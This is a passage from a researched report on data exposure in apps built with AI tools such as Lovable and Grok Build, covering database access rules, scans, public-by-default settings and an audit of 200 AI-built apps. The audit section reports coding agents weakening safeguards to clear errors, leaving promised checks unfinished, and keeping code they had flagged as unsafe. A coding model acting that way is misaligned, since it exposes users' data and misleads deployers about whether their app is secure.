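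| Rule for reading the table | Ana can read | Ben can read | A stranger can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | Both records | Both records | Both records |
| Anyone may read | Both records | Both records | Both records |
| Anyone logged in may read | Both records | Both records | Nothing, unless strangers can sign up |
| Members may read their own record | Ana's record | Ben's record | Nothing |
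| Row-level security on, but no rules written | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the first four rules, Ana sees the same page, because the page requests only her record. The secretary could log in as Ana and then as Ben, try every button and find nothing wrong. Only the last setting visibly breaks the app. Someone who loosens the rules until the page works could easily stop at an unsafe one. Datadog suggests this happens with storage buckets.

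A site needs separate rules for changing records. Otherwise, it could hide Ben's phone number from strangers but still let them overwrite it. Palmer also points out that the rules apply to whole records. If the club lets members see each other's names so that they can arrange matches, the same rule lets them see each other's phone numbers, unless these are in a separate table. The club should decide whether members can see each other's numbers.

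Developers made this mistake before AI app builders existed. Google's Firebase also encourages developers to connect their apps directly to the database. *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) describes a scan that found over 124 million unprotected records across 900 sites and apps, and attributes such mistakes to "a lot of development teams". Only 24% of the owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem.

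### Palmer's scan of Lovable's showcase

Matt Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable. On 20 March 2025, he found that he could read the whole user table of Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. The table contained about 500 email addresses. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer says that Lovable denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down.

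Palmer and his colleague Kody Low then checked 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, or 10.3%, strangers could read data that the access rules should have protected. The data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other companies' services, which a thief could use at the app owner's expense. The scan covered only home pages, so it missed anything behind a login. Showcased apps may also differ from the rest, since they are probably more polished but also more likely to be finished and in use, with real data to expose.

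Palmer's employer competes with Lovable and stood to gain from his findings, but an engineer at the software company Palantir independently reported the same problem on 14 April, after extracting home addresses and the amounts people owed.

Some of the faulty sites were Lovable's own. A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, and Palmer got his list of showcased apps from a Lovable database that also lacked row-level security. When he returned to Linkable in May, the rules seemed to restrict logged-in users, but visitors who weren't logged in could still read and write data. He added a record marked as paid without paying. Microsoft's teams had also left their own Power Apps portals open. At both companies, people who presumably knew the platform better than most customers did made the same mistake.

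### CVE-2025-48757 and the dispute over responsibility

After seeing no fix he considered meaningful, Palmer published his findings on 29 May 2025. They are listed as CVE-2025-48757 in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) shows a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It also shows that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

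This resembles the Shared Responsibility Model that Amazon uses for cloud storage, and it has some merit. The right access rule depends on what the data is for. "Anyone may read" suits a calendar of matches but not a list of medical conditions, and the customer knows best what kind of data an app will hold.

An S3 customer exposes a bucket by changing its permissions, but Lovable's AI connects the app to the database, and a customer who can't read code may not know that row-level security rules exist. Palmer and Low suspected that many of Lovable's users did not fully understand these rules. It is reasonable to hold customers responsible for choosing to publish data, but harder to defend holding them responsible for a rule they never saw.

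If the app description a customer types mentions members and their phone numbers, Lovable has enough information to start with a rule that lets members read only their own records. A customer who wanted more open access could then ask for it.

### What Crissy Field found in November 2026

*Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the largest scan of Lovable apps, which came out in November 2026. Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, carried it out with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. Crissy Field searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the period from December 2025 to September 2026 and found 159,041 Lovable projects. It examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 (71%) sent database records to the browser on the first visit, without a login. On 7,403 sites, the records included email addresses.

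Some databases are meant to be readable without a login, so the 71% isn't a leak rate. A restaurant that keeps its menu in a database, for example, has to let anyone read it. Email addresses are a better sign of a leak, but Crissy Field warns that some were public contact addresses or test data.

The best estimate of real leaks is about 4,000 apps. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports that Crissy Field used a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to find apps that exposed sensitive data, and it flagged about that many with at least 85% confidence. Ganglani gives this as 15.9% of all Lovable apps using Supabase, but that percentage fits only the 24,664 that sent records. The share of all 34,545 is between 11% and 12%. If the classifier's confidence is accurate, at most about 600 of the 4,000 should be false alarms.

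Some of these apps are large, though most may be small. Crissy Field's examples of exposed data include a forum with more than 80,000 profiles, over 200,000 chat messages, more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers.

The scan probably missed leaks too. Crissy Field didn't download whole databases, and it skipped apps that use Lovable's own database service, introduced in late 2025. Because the scan never logged in, it also couldn't find apps that show every member's data to every other member. On the other hand, Crissy Field sells security checks, so it benefits from alarming results. Common Crawl's selection also isn't representative of all Lovable apps.

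### Why the scans disagree

Two other scans in 2026 looked at Supabase databases more generally. Cornelißen reports that Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. UpGuard, which had found the exposed Power Apps lists in 2021, published a much larger scan in September. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard could read 16,326 databases without logging in. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites, and 9,104 of the readable databases held personal data.

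| Scan | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 apps in Lovable's showcase, home pages only | 170 (10%) with badly protected data |
| Helm, May 2026 | 670 German websites | Almost half of the Supabase databases open |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | 16,326 readable databases (equal to 5% of the websites) |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | About 4,000 (11–12%) flagged as exposing sensitive data |

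Much of the spread in results probably comes from how the researchers searched. UpGuard asked each website for one table, called "users". If the tennis club had named its table "members", it would have passed even if anyone could read it. UpGuard also found some of its websites through Chrome's browsing data, which would tend to leave out sites with few visitors. Helm's sample was small and limited to one country.

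The table can't be read as a trend because none of the scans checked the same apps at two different times. Palmer's 10% and Crissy Field's 11–12% are close but not directly comparable, since Palmer's total included apps without a Supabase database and Crissy Field counted only data that its classifier labeled sensitive.

### Are AI-built apps worse than those of professional firms?

UpGuard's sample is the most likely of the four to include many professionally built sites, because it covers websites that use Supabase regardless of how they were built. According to Loupia, UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents, but the published totals don't separate those apps from others. UpGuard's 5% rate is about half of Palmer's rate for Lovable apps, but the difference could easily come from UpGuard requesting only one table.

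A comparison with venture-funded start-ups would be unreliable even if the researchers used the same scan for both groups. Start-ups that employ engineers can put their own server in front of the database, and a scan for directly readable tables would then find nothing, even if the server had flaws. Some start-ups' public websites also do little more than describe the product, which is hosted with its data at another address. A result of zero leaks might therefore reflect a different design, and would not show that the engineers write better access rules.

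That would still be useful to know, because if professionals avoid the problem by adding a server, a platform could make that design choice for everyone. But to learn whether novices write worse rules than professionals, researchers would have to compare apps of similar age and size that connect directly to a database and hold personal data. They would also need to know who built each app, which none of these scans recorded.

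### Moltbook and an app for students

A flawed app can also gain a large audience before anyone checks it. Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Within three days, outsiders had gained access to 1.5 million authentication tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The cause was a Supabase database without row-level security (see the first row of the tennis club's table).

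An authentication token works like a password that one program presents to another. Anyone who copies it can act as the account it belongs to until the site cancels it. Moltbook's leak was therefore worse than a leak of email addresses alone, because a stranger who read the database could also take control of accounts.

The Next Web also describes an education app that Lovable hosted and featured on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in it, six of them critical. The worst was a reversed login check, which gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked people who had logged in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Khan reported the flaws to Lovable, which closed his support ticket without replying. Lovable had evidently featured the app without checking who could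 read its users' data.

### Lovable's scans before publication

Lovable added a security scan on 24 April 2025, about five weeks after Palmer's first email, but it checked only whether a rule existed. In the tennis club's case, it would have caught a table with row-level security off but passed one with the rule "anyone may read", which exposes the same records. Palmer argued that the scan gave users a false sense of security.

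By November 2026, Lovable had two security scans. A quick one runs automatically when a customer publishes an app and checks for problems such as missing access rules. A deeper one runs only if the customer opens the security page and starts it. Lovable acknowledges that neither scan guarantees complete security.

Leaving the deeper scan to the customer limits its value. As with Spring's password protection, people may never switch on a safeguard they have to find, and Lovable's customers have little reason to suspect that anything is missing. Running the deeper scan at publication would use more computing time and delay some harmless apps. Lovable could limit the delay by requiring the scan only for apps that store personal data.

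Even a thorough scan can't always distinguish a mistaken broad rule from an intended one, as Microsoft found with lists of vaccination sites. But many of the worst cases take little judgement to find. A program could create two test members and try to read one's record while logged in as the other, then try again without logging in. For the club's app, this would catch all three unsafe rules in the table.

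Crissy Field found the exposed apps in web pages archived after Lovable introduced its first scan, so scanning hadn't solved the problem. But the archive dates don't show when customers built the apps, and some may have gone online before the scan existed.

### Supabase's defaults, by route

Supabase already turned on row-level security by default for tables created through the editor in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their databases. People who created tables another way, such as with SQL, the standard language for database commands, had to turn it on themselves. Ganglani's description of the protection as off by default is therefore right only for those tables.

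AI tools typically create tables outside the dashboard, so the dashboard's safe default did not protect many of the people who relied on an AI. Similarly, Amazon's 2018 default covered only buckets made on its website. The Next Web reports that Bolt, another AI app builder, also left row-level security off by default.

Supabase changed a different default in 2026. Row-level security controls which records a visitor can see, but a separate permission, called a *grant*, controls whether the visitor can reach the table at all. Supabase used to give anonymous and logged-in visitors this permission automatically on every new table in the standard part of the database. The grant let them add, change and delete records as well as read them, so a stranger could empty the table if nobody had turned on row-level security.

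Under the new default, described in Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026), visitors can't reach a new table until someone grants them access, however the table was created. Supabase explains that when it started, a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security. Now agents and AI platforms also create tables, often without anyone reviewing the change. By December 2026, AI agents were creating 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, so a default that worked only in the dashboard would have missed most of them.

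Supabase announced the change on 28 April 2026 and began making it the default for new projects on 30 May. On 30 October it extended the change to existing projects, but only for tables created from then on. Unlike Amazon, Supabase covered every route from the start. It also planned four rounds of emails to the owners of active projects, because apps that relied on new tables being reachable would stop working properly.

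Forgetting to set a permission now leaves a new table closed, which is a real improvement, but an AI agent could still expose the table while fixing an error. When an app tries to read a table without a grant, Supabase returns an error message that includes the command for granting access, so that an agent can correct its own mistake. The example in Supabase's announcement gives read access to anonymous visitors. If an agent runs such a command without also turning on row-level security, strangers can read the table again. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the rules as a unit, and offers instructions for agents that include the grant. But the new default doesn't enforce this, and row-level security itself works as before.

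Existing tables keep their old permissions, so the databases the scans found stay exposed unless their owners act. About three quarters of the owners warned after the Firebase scan did not act. When Microsoft closed the feeds on existing Power Apps sites, it accepted the risk of breaking those sites. Supabase would face the same choice on a larger scale, because apps that connect directly to their databases stop working when Supabase closes their tables. It could start by closing tables that have no row-level security and that no app has used for months.

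UpGuard published its scan in September 2026, and Crissy Field's data ends that month, so neither can show what happened after 30 October. Comparing tables from just before and just after that date could show this, especially if the comparison counted how many of the new tables had been opened to everyone by agents.

### A flaw in Lovable's own system

Lovable's argument that customers are responsible for their data applies to the apps they build. In April 2026, however, a security researcher disclosed a flaw in Lovable's own system that let anyone with a free account retrieve another user's profile, along with the source code and database credentials of that user's public projects. The system didn't properly check whether an account was entitled to the data it requested. This is the same kind of mistake as the rule "anyone logged in may read", but Lovable's engineers made it for thousands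 of projects at once.

The researcher had reported the flaw on 3 March through Lovable's bug bounty programme. The Next Web reports that Lovable fixed it for new projects but not for existing ones, then closed a follow-up report as a duplicate. When the researcher went public on 20 April, 48 days after the first report, projects from before November 2025 were still open. One belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit, and gave access to real people's names, job titles and payment-service customer numbers.

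Lovable first denied a data breach and said the data was intentionally visible. It then conceded that its documentation was unclear about what "public" meant. Next, it blamed HackerOne, the company that handled its vulnerability reports, for closing them without passing them on. Later the same day, it partly apologised.

The explanation about "public" deserves some weight, because a setting can work as designed and still mislead people. A club secretary who makes a project public probably wants members to be able to visit the site, and may not realise that strangers can also read its code and the conversation that produced it. But the secretary could not have fixed Lovable's checks or learned about the March report. Only Lovable could have protected older projects from this flaw, and it had already written a fix for new ones.

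## Public or private on publication: Grok Build compared with ChatGPT

Lovable admitted that its documentation was unclear about what "public" meant. On some platforms, a creator can make an app public without thinking about it, because public is the default. Grok, from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), and ChatGPT, from OpenAI, can both build an app from a description and put it online at its own web address. Apps that the security company Claroc published with Grok were open to anyone by default, while an app it shared from ChatGPT was open only to its creator.

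### One preselected option

SpaceXAI launched its app builder, Grok Build, on 28 July 2026 for subscribers to a single plan and opened it to every plan on 19 August. No app goes public until its creator clicks Publish. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that the next screen, as Claroc saw it in a paid account, offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", with the first already selected. The launch announcement, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), includes a picture of the screen that shows the same option.

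Suppose the tennis club's secretary uses Grok to make a page of members' phone numbers, clicks Publish and emails the link to the members. They can all open it, so nobody complains, and the secretary may never realize that outsiders can open it too. With ChatGPT, the first member to try the link couldn't get in and would probably tell the secretary, who would then have to decide who should have access. The private default therefore makes a wrong setting easier to notice, though the secretary might still respond to the complaint by making the page public.

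### What Claroc found

Claroc published its study on 10 November, less than three months after Grok Build opened to everyone. Claroc collected addresses ending in grok.me, the domain that hosts the apps, and loaded each app's first page once without signing in.

| What Claroc counted or estimated | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses tried | 43,551 |
| Apps still online | 37,571 |
| Apps that required a sign-in | 1,993 |
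| Apps that opened without one | 35,578 (94.7% of those online) |
| Open apps with internal business or personal data | about 1 in 10 (roughly 3,600) |
| Open apps with material rated high or critical | about 2% (roughly 700) |

Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages, which their creators presumably wanted strangers to see. The serious cases included a hospital group's searchable list of more than 3,500 employees, a briefing on a patient in intensive care, and a fire department's live shift board. A contractor's timesheet app sent every visitor's browser code containing 18 plain-text passwords. According to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026), Claroc used automated screening and manual review to estimate that 650 to 800 apps held private data. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) adds that this estimate comes from a sample.

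The 94.7% counted as open would include apps with their own login page, because that first page loads for everyone. Some of the 35,578 apps may therefore protect their data.

Most of the apps in this sample that held internal or personal data were open to anyone. About 3,600 such apps were open, and another 1,993 apps required a sign-in. Even if every app requiring a sign-in held internal or personal data, roughly 64% of the apps with such data were open. If some of the sign-in apps held no such data, the share was higher.

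Creators changed Grok Build's visibility setting much less often than Android developers removed the block on unencrypted connections. That block sometimes interfered with developers' work, whereas a public app works for everyone its creator wants to reach.

### Why a hard-to-guess address doesn't stay secret

Grok suggests four random words as an app's name, and about half the names that Claroc found followed this pattern. If we assume Grok chooses from 2,000 words, there are 16 trillion possible names, far too many to guess. Unlike the researchers who scanned Amazon's buckets, Claroc didn't need to guess names.

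When someone opens an app, their computer first looks up the app's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Passive DNS services collect records of these lookups, mainly so that security teams can investigate attacks and phishing. Anyone with an account can search the records for names ending in grok.me. If even one club member opens the secretary's link, the app's address could be added to these records.

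SpaceXSI's launch announcement told creators that they could open an app to "just you, anyone with the link, or the whole internet". In practice, the last two differ little, because people who were never sent the link can find it. The label is therefore a problem of its own, since even a creator who read all the options and chose "Anyone with the link" for a page meant for 12 colleagues would have exposed it.

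A platform could fix part of this by moving the random words from the site name to the part of the address after it. As Popular AI notes, DNS lookups contain only the site name. People could still forward the link, and search engines could still list it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Grok-Apps offen*, recalls that Forbes found more than 370,000 shared Grok conversations in search engines in August 2025.

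SpaceXSI also had a recent public warning from a case at Meta. In October 2026, Claroc reported that it had found over 6,800 shared conversations from Muse, Meta's AI agent, by searching a DNS archive. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) explains that each address included the conversation's title, so anyone searching the archive could see what people had discussed without opening the link. The conversations included a loan application and a list of staff holidays. *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Meta then suspended sharing for all Muse users. Claroc published its Grok findings about three weeks later.

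### The sign-in code that Grok wrote

Claroc built two test apps with made-up data to see what protection Grok would add, and published both with the preselected setting. Grok gave the first app, a contact list, a database but no sign-in, so the researchers could add a contact from a private browser window. The next visitor saw the new entry.

The second was a customer list for a sales team of four. Although this one looked protected because Grok gave it buttons for signing in with Google or X, the code made anyone who signed in a team member before it checked for membership, so everyone passed the check. The researchers signed in with a Google account that nobody had invited, then viewed every customer, edited one record and deleted another.

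Signing in identifies a visitor, but the app must separately check what that visitor may do. If that check fails, members would see nothing wrong, as with the unsafe rules in Lovable's apps, and only a test with an outsider's account would reveal the problem.

Two apps are too few to tell how often Grok makes this mistake, but they show why the sharing setting matters even for an app with a login. The "Invited users" setting would presumably have blocked the outsider before the faulty code ran. A private default can therefore limit the damage from mistakes in generated code, including the kind found in Lovable's apps, where database rules were missing. This protection lasts only until the creator opens the app to everyone.

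### How far the comparison with ChatGPT goes

ChatGPT's app builder also gives each app its own name under a shared domain, so DNS archives can record those names. But when Claroc shared a test app there, access stayed on "Only me" until the researchers changed it. With that setting, someone else who found the app's address in an archive could not open the app.

Nobody has published the share of ChatGPT apps that are open, so the size of the default's effect is unknown. If most ChatGPT creators switch to the widest setting as soon as a colleague can't open their app, the two products may end up with similar numbers of exposed apps. The two products may also attract different creators. SpaceXSI promoted its builder partly as a way to post games on X, and someone who posts a game would want it open under either default.

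Claroc's sample also over-represents open apps. A DNS archive includes only names that someone has looked up, and private apps get fewer lookups than widely shared ones. The open share of all published Grok apps is therefore probably below 94.7%. Claroc saw the publishing screen in a paid account, and other accounts may have had a different default.

SpaceXSI could measure the effect by making apps public by default for half its new creators and private for the other half, then counting how many apps with personal data end up public in each group. OpenAI could publish the share of its users' apps that anyone can open.

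### Apps by staff of X and SpaceXSI

Employees of SpaceXSI and the social network X had made 24 of the open apps. One was a confidential plan for training a new salesperson, which listed the addresses of internal systems. Another mapped 594 sales accounts. A third was an advertising proposal to a US federal agency, marked "confidential".

SpaceXSI says that its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. Since the 24 apps were open, Januschewsky concludes that either staff deliberately made confidential documents public or the setting wasn't what the company said. Other explanations are less damning. Staff may have used personal accounts, or SpaceXSI may have introduced the private setting after some of these apps went online. Employees may also have switched to "Anyone with the link" to show an app to a colleague, believing that nobody else could find it.

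The 24 apps are therefore uncertain evidence about the default. The company's own staff may have failed to change an open default or overridden a private one. Either way, working for Grok's maker didn't keep them from exposing confidential material. If SpaceXSI did give its staff a private default, it considered it practical for them while giving at least some paying customers an open one. The company could reply that its salespeople handle confidential documents, whereas most customers make games.

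Claroc also found internal data from 30 other organisations, in fields from construction and energy to healthcare and defence. Twenty-six have more than 1,000 employees, and six are in the Fortune 500. As with the famous bucket leaks, large organisations may be overrepresented because they are easier to recognise. Claroc also can't say how many employees of these organisations published apps and kept them private.

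These companies can afford security departments, but a sales manager can publish an app without contacting one. The apps included sales maps and shift boards, which suggests that many of their creators worked outside IT. A deployer can be far less skilled than their organisation, and the platform's default is one of the few safeguards that applies directly to the deployer.

### RedAccess and four other platforms

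An earlier study suggests that the problem extends well beyond Grok. In May 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. RedAccess found the assets while studying "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's permission.

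PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* explains that these platforms host apps on their own domains by default. RedAccess found thousands of apps without a DNS archive by searching Google and Bing for those domains together with other search terms. This method misses open apps that no search engine has listed.

Axios checked several of the apps itself, including one that contained internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and one that described active clinical trials across the UK. RedAccess also found conversations with patients at a children's long-term care facility. Even a security company, with staff who knew about security, had exposed an app it used to sort reports of incidents affecting its customers.

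RedAccess's 1.3% isn't comparable with Claroc's one in ten. RedAccess counted "assets", which may be a broader category than apps, and looked for sensitive corporate data, while Claroc's wider figure also includes less sensitive internal information. Some of the tools in the RedAccess study made apps public unless users changed the setting, but Axios doesn't say which, so the study can't be used to separate the effect of the default from that of the user's choice.

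### Is visibility the user's choice?

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that users choose whether their apps are public, that public apps are supposed to be accessible, and that changing the setting takes one click. A Base44 spokesperson compared a public app to any public web page and said that the owners of two of the reported apps had deliberately made them public. Base44 and Lovable also complained that RedAccess hadn't supplied the addresses they needed to investigate. Netlify didn't comment. No platform announced a new default in the replies that Axios published.

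Some apps that Axios had seen were no longer public a few days later, after the companies involved learned of the findings. That suggests that at least some of the exposures were unintended. It's hard to tell for the rest, because when a platform preselects the public setting, an app made public on purpose looks the same as one whose creator never noticed the setting. Under a private default, an app would be public only if someone had changed the setting.

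SpaceXSI defended itself similarly, saying that apps stay private until their creators share them and that publishing takes several steps. Claroc agreed that publishing is deliberate, but argued that extra clicks don't protect anyone if the public option is already selected on the last screen. Claroc has the better argument, since deciding to put an app online and deciding who may open it are separate choices.

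An open default saves most creators some effort. About 32,000 of the open apps held nothing that Claroc considered internal or personal. If each of their creators had needed five extra seconds to change a private setting (an invented figure), the total would have been about 44 hours. A few creators would have overlooked the setting and wondered why nobody was using their app. But 650 to 800 apps contained private data, in many cases about patients, employees and customers who had no part in the choice. Even without the legal duty of privacy by default, the inconvenience to creators seems minor compared with exposing these people's data.

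Claroc, which sells security services for AI-built apps, gave SpaceXSI little time to respond. It first wrote on 8 November, reported 22 more staff apps on 9 November and published on 10 November. SpaceXSI took down all 24 staff apps but left other users' apps online. Januschewsky, citing the news site The Decoder, says that SpaceXSI didn't promise to contact the creators, so Claroc began writing to the affected organisations itself. Closing every open app would have broken thousands of harmless ones, which SpaceXSI could have avoided by emailing the creators instead.

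Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reports that no general change to Grok's publishing settings had been confirmed by 12 November. The company had moved faster in July, when users complained that its separate tool for programmers, also named Grok Build, could upload the entire folder they ran it in. One user said the upload included a password database and private documents. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) reports that the company had disabled the feature by the day after the outcry.

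## An audit of 200 AI-built applications, and what made the code safer

The scans of Lovable and Grok apps covered only what a stranger could see in a browser, so they missed most mistakes deeper in the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (June 2026, later revised), Junquan Deng, Zhiyu Fan and Ruijie Meng audited the code of 200 live apps and worked out how the flaws had arisen. They then had an AI agent redo the work behind 70 of the flaws under different conditions, to see what would have prevented them.

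### How the audit worked

AI coding tools leave traces in the projects they work on. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, keeps its settings in a folder with a recognisable name, and Lovable puts its name in the page's code. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for these traces and kept the projects in which AI had done at least 90% of the work. That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web apps. The median project had about 8,250 lines of code and took just over eight days from first commit to last. About 11% of the web apps were live at a public address, and the researchers took the 200 they audited from these.

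Two AI agents each reviewed every app twice, using a different set of security instructions each time, which gave four reports per app. An AI model then merged duplicate findings and removed minor ones, such as missing security headers (settings that tell browsers to block certain attacks). Two of the researchers separately judged each remaining finding, and it counted as a flaw only if both thought an attacker could exploit it.

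As a check, two outside security researchers audited 20 apps without seeing the reports and found nothing the process had missed. Because they audited only 20 apps, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

### Flaws in nine apps out of ten

The audit found 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated about 66% of the flaws critical or high in severity. The most common type, found in 64% of apps, was broken access control, which lets people read or change things they shouldn't. The tennis club's app would have this flaw if any member could read everyone else's record. More than half the apps had faulty login checks, and more than half let attackers insert their own commands or code.

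This is far above the 10–12% of Lovable apps in which Palmer and Crissy Field found exposed data, but those scans looked for only one kind of mistake. More than half of the flaws in the audit were in server-side code, which an outside scan can't read.

Apps with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws each, compared with 12 for apps with more than 20,000 lines, but they had almost four times as many flaws per line. Only 15 of the audited apps were that small, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

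The 91% applies to public GitHub projects with traces of two tools, so it leaves out people who never put their code on GitHub. The audit had no data on how skilled the builders were. It also had no comparison group of apps written by people, so it can't show that AI-built apps are worse.

### How human-written code compares

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide part of that comparison in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, before and after each commit, and counted the new matches.

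| Who wrote the committed code | New flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| A person | 0.12 |
| A person and an agent together | 0.15 |
| An agent, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

Code written almost entirely by agents had nearly four times as many new flaws per line as code written by people. Some of that gap may come from the kind of work developers give to agents, since there are more ways to make a security mistake in a login page than in a colour scheme. Semgrep also flags patterns that may be harmless.

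The gap is hard to attribute to novices. Even in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, the most common type of user (36.7%) was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", someone with a clear goal who corrects the agent meticulously. Users also objected to the agent's work about as often in these sessions as in others. They may have objected mostly to problems they could see, such as a button that didn't work.

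### Where the flaws came from

Deng and colleagues traced each of the 1,186 flaws through the code, its comments and the project's history. They attributed 55.5% to security rules that nobody had stated. One app, for example, displayed information from another service without neutralising any code hidden in it, so an attacker could run that code in a visitor's browser. As with Lovable's database rules, the page looks the same with or without the protection.

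Another 14.7% came from designs that were good enough only for a demonstration. One app used Base64 to "encrypt" the tokens for its users' accounts on another service, then stored them in the browser. A comment in the code said this was for a demo, but the app went live with it. Some of the freelancers in the password experiments had also used Base64 as if it were encryption.

Steps that the agent left to the user caused 6.1% of the flaws. One app saved copies of its database as files and left the user to keep them out of the project's public GitHub page. The user uploaded them, exposing people's email addresses and hashed passwords. An experienced programmer would probably have known to exclude the files. Of the three causes, this one is most directly tied to the deployer's skill, and it accounts for the fewest flaws.

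Agents also lost track of their own work. In 9.3% of cases they added a protection to new code but not to older code that needed it, and in 8.4% they weakened a safeguard to get rid of an error. In another 4.2% they put off a job and never finished it. One live app logged in anyone who typed a registered email address, because the agent had left a note to add the password check later and never did.

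Only 0.8% came from users who explicitly asked for something unsafe. One of them told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which just shifts each character a few places. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could see such an instruction only if it had been saved with the project. For the same reason, they couldn't always tell whether a rule had gone unstated or the agent had ignored it.

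### Replaying 70 flaws

For the replay experiment, the researchers restored each project to a point just before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw came back. In the baseline setup, Claude Code ran with its usual settings and received an ordinary request from a non-expert. Each of the seven other setups changed one thing. The researchers ran all eight setups three times on each of the 70 flaws, for a total of 1,680 runs.

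In one setup, the researchers added a ready-made set of security instructions to the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, standing instructions and checks. A platform could do the same for all its users. Other setups changed the model or the wording of the request.

| What changed | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 54 | 25.7% |
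| Security instructions in the harness | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |
| Weaker model | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 55 | 26.2% |

In the remaining two setups, the user asked for well-structured code or told the agent to review its own changes. The flaw returned in 98 of 420 runs across both setups.

Asking for production-ready code and putting security instructions in the harness each cut the rate by more than half. Their results differed by only two runs, so neither is clearly better. The experiment checked only whether one known flaw came back, so it would have missed any other flaw the agent introduced.

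An earlier version of the paper replayed 15 flaws from three projects. The flaw returned in 40% of baseline runs, 13% of runs with the request for production-ready code and 56% with the detailed technical request. The larger experiment showed the same pattern for these requests. The results for the models were less consistent between the two versions. In the earlier one, the weaker model did no worse than the baseline and the stronger one did slightly better.

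That version also suggests why a stronger model may not help overall. The stronger model repeated flaws caused by missing knowledge in 2 of 15 runs, compared with 9 for the baseline model. But it repeated flaws caused by putting quick results first in 10 of 15 runs, compared with 6. It may have had more security knowledge but been just as likely to take shortcuts. The numbers are small, but *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* also found no significant security benefit from giving developers the paid version of Gemini instead of the free one.

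In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent named the risk but left the unsafe code in place. It often put a warning in a comment. A programmer might read the comment and act on it, but the club secretary doesn't read the code and so wouldn't see it.

### A detailed prompt is not a skilled user

The detailed technical request was meant to sound like a professional's, but it made the code less safe, which is the most surprising result for the selection argument. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security, but they didn't test this explanation. The technical detail may also have steered the agent back towards the original, flawed design.

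The researchers wrote all the requests themselves, so the experiment compared wordings rather than people and doesn't show that skilled users get worse results. A skilled user also does more than write the first message. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used the company's model Claude to rate the user's expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The detailed request in the replay experiment imitated only the precision.

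Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Expertise here meant understanding the task, not programming in general. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if they have never used the programming language. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

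Anthropic measured whether people got what they wanted, so an app with an unsecured database might well count as a success. Claude also judged users' expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Still, the figures suggest that getting an app working is becoming less dependent on programming skill. If so, the people who can deploy apps will include more who have never had a reason to learn about security.

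### Which requests make code safer

Technical detail can help if it is about security. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote 100 app descriptions and had two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each build every app with and without an extra paragraph of security instructions. The paragraph told them, for example, to hash passwords with bcrypt or Argon2 and to let users act only on their own data. Automated scanners checked the resulting 400 apps.

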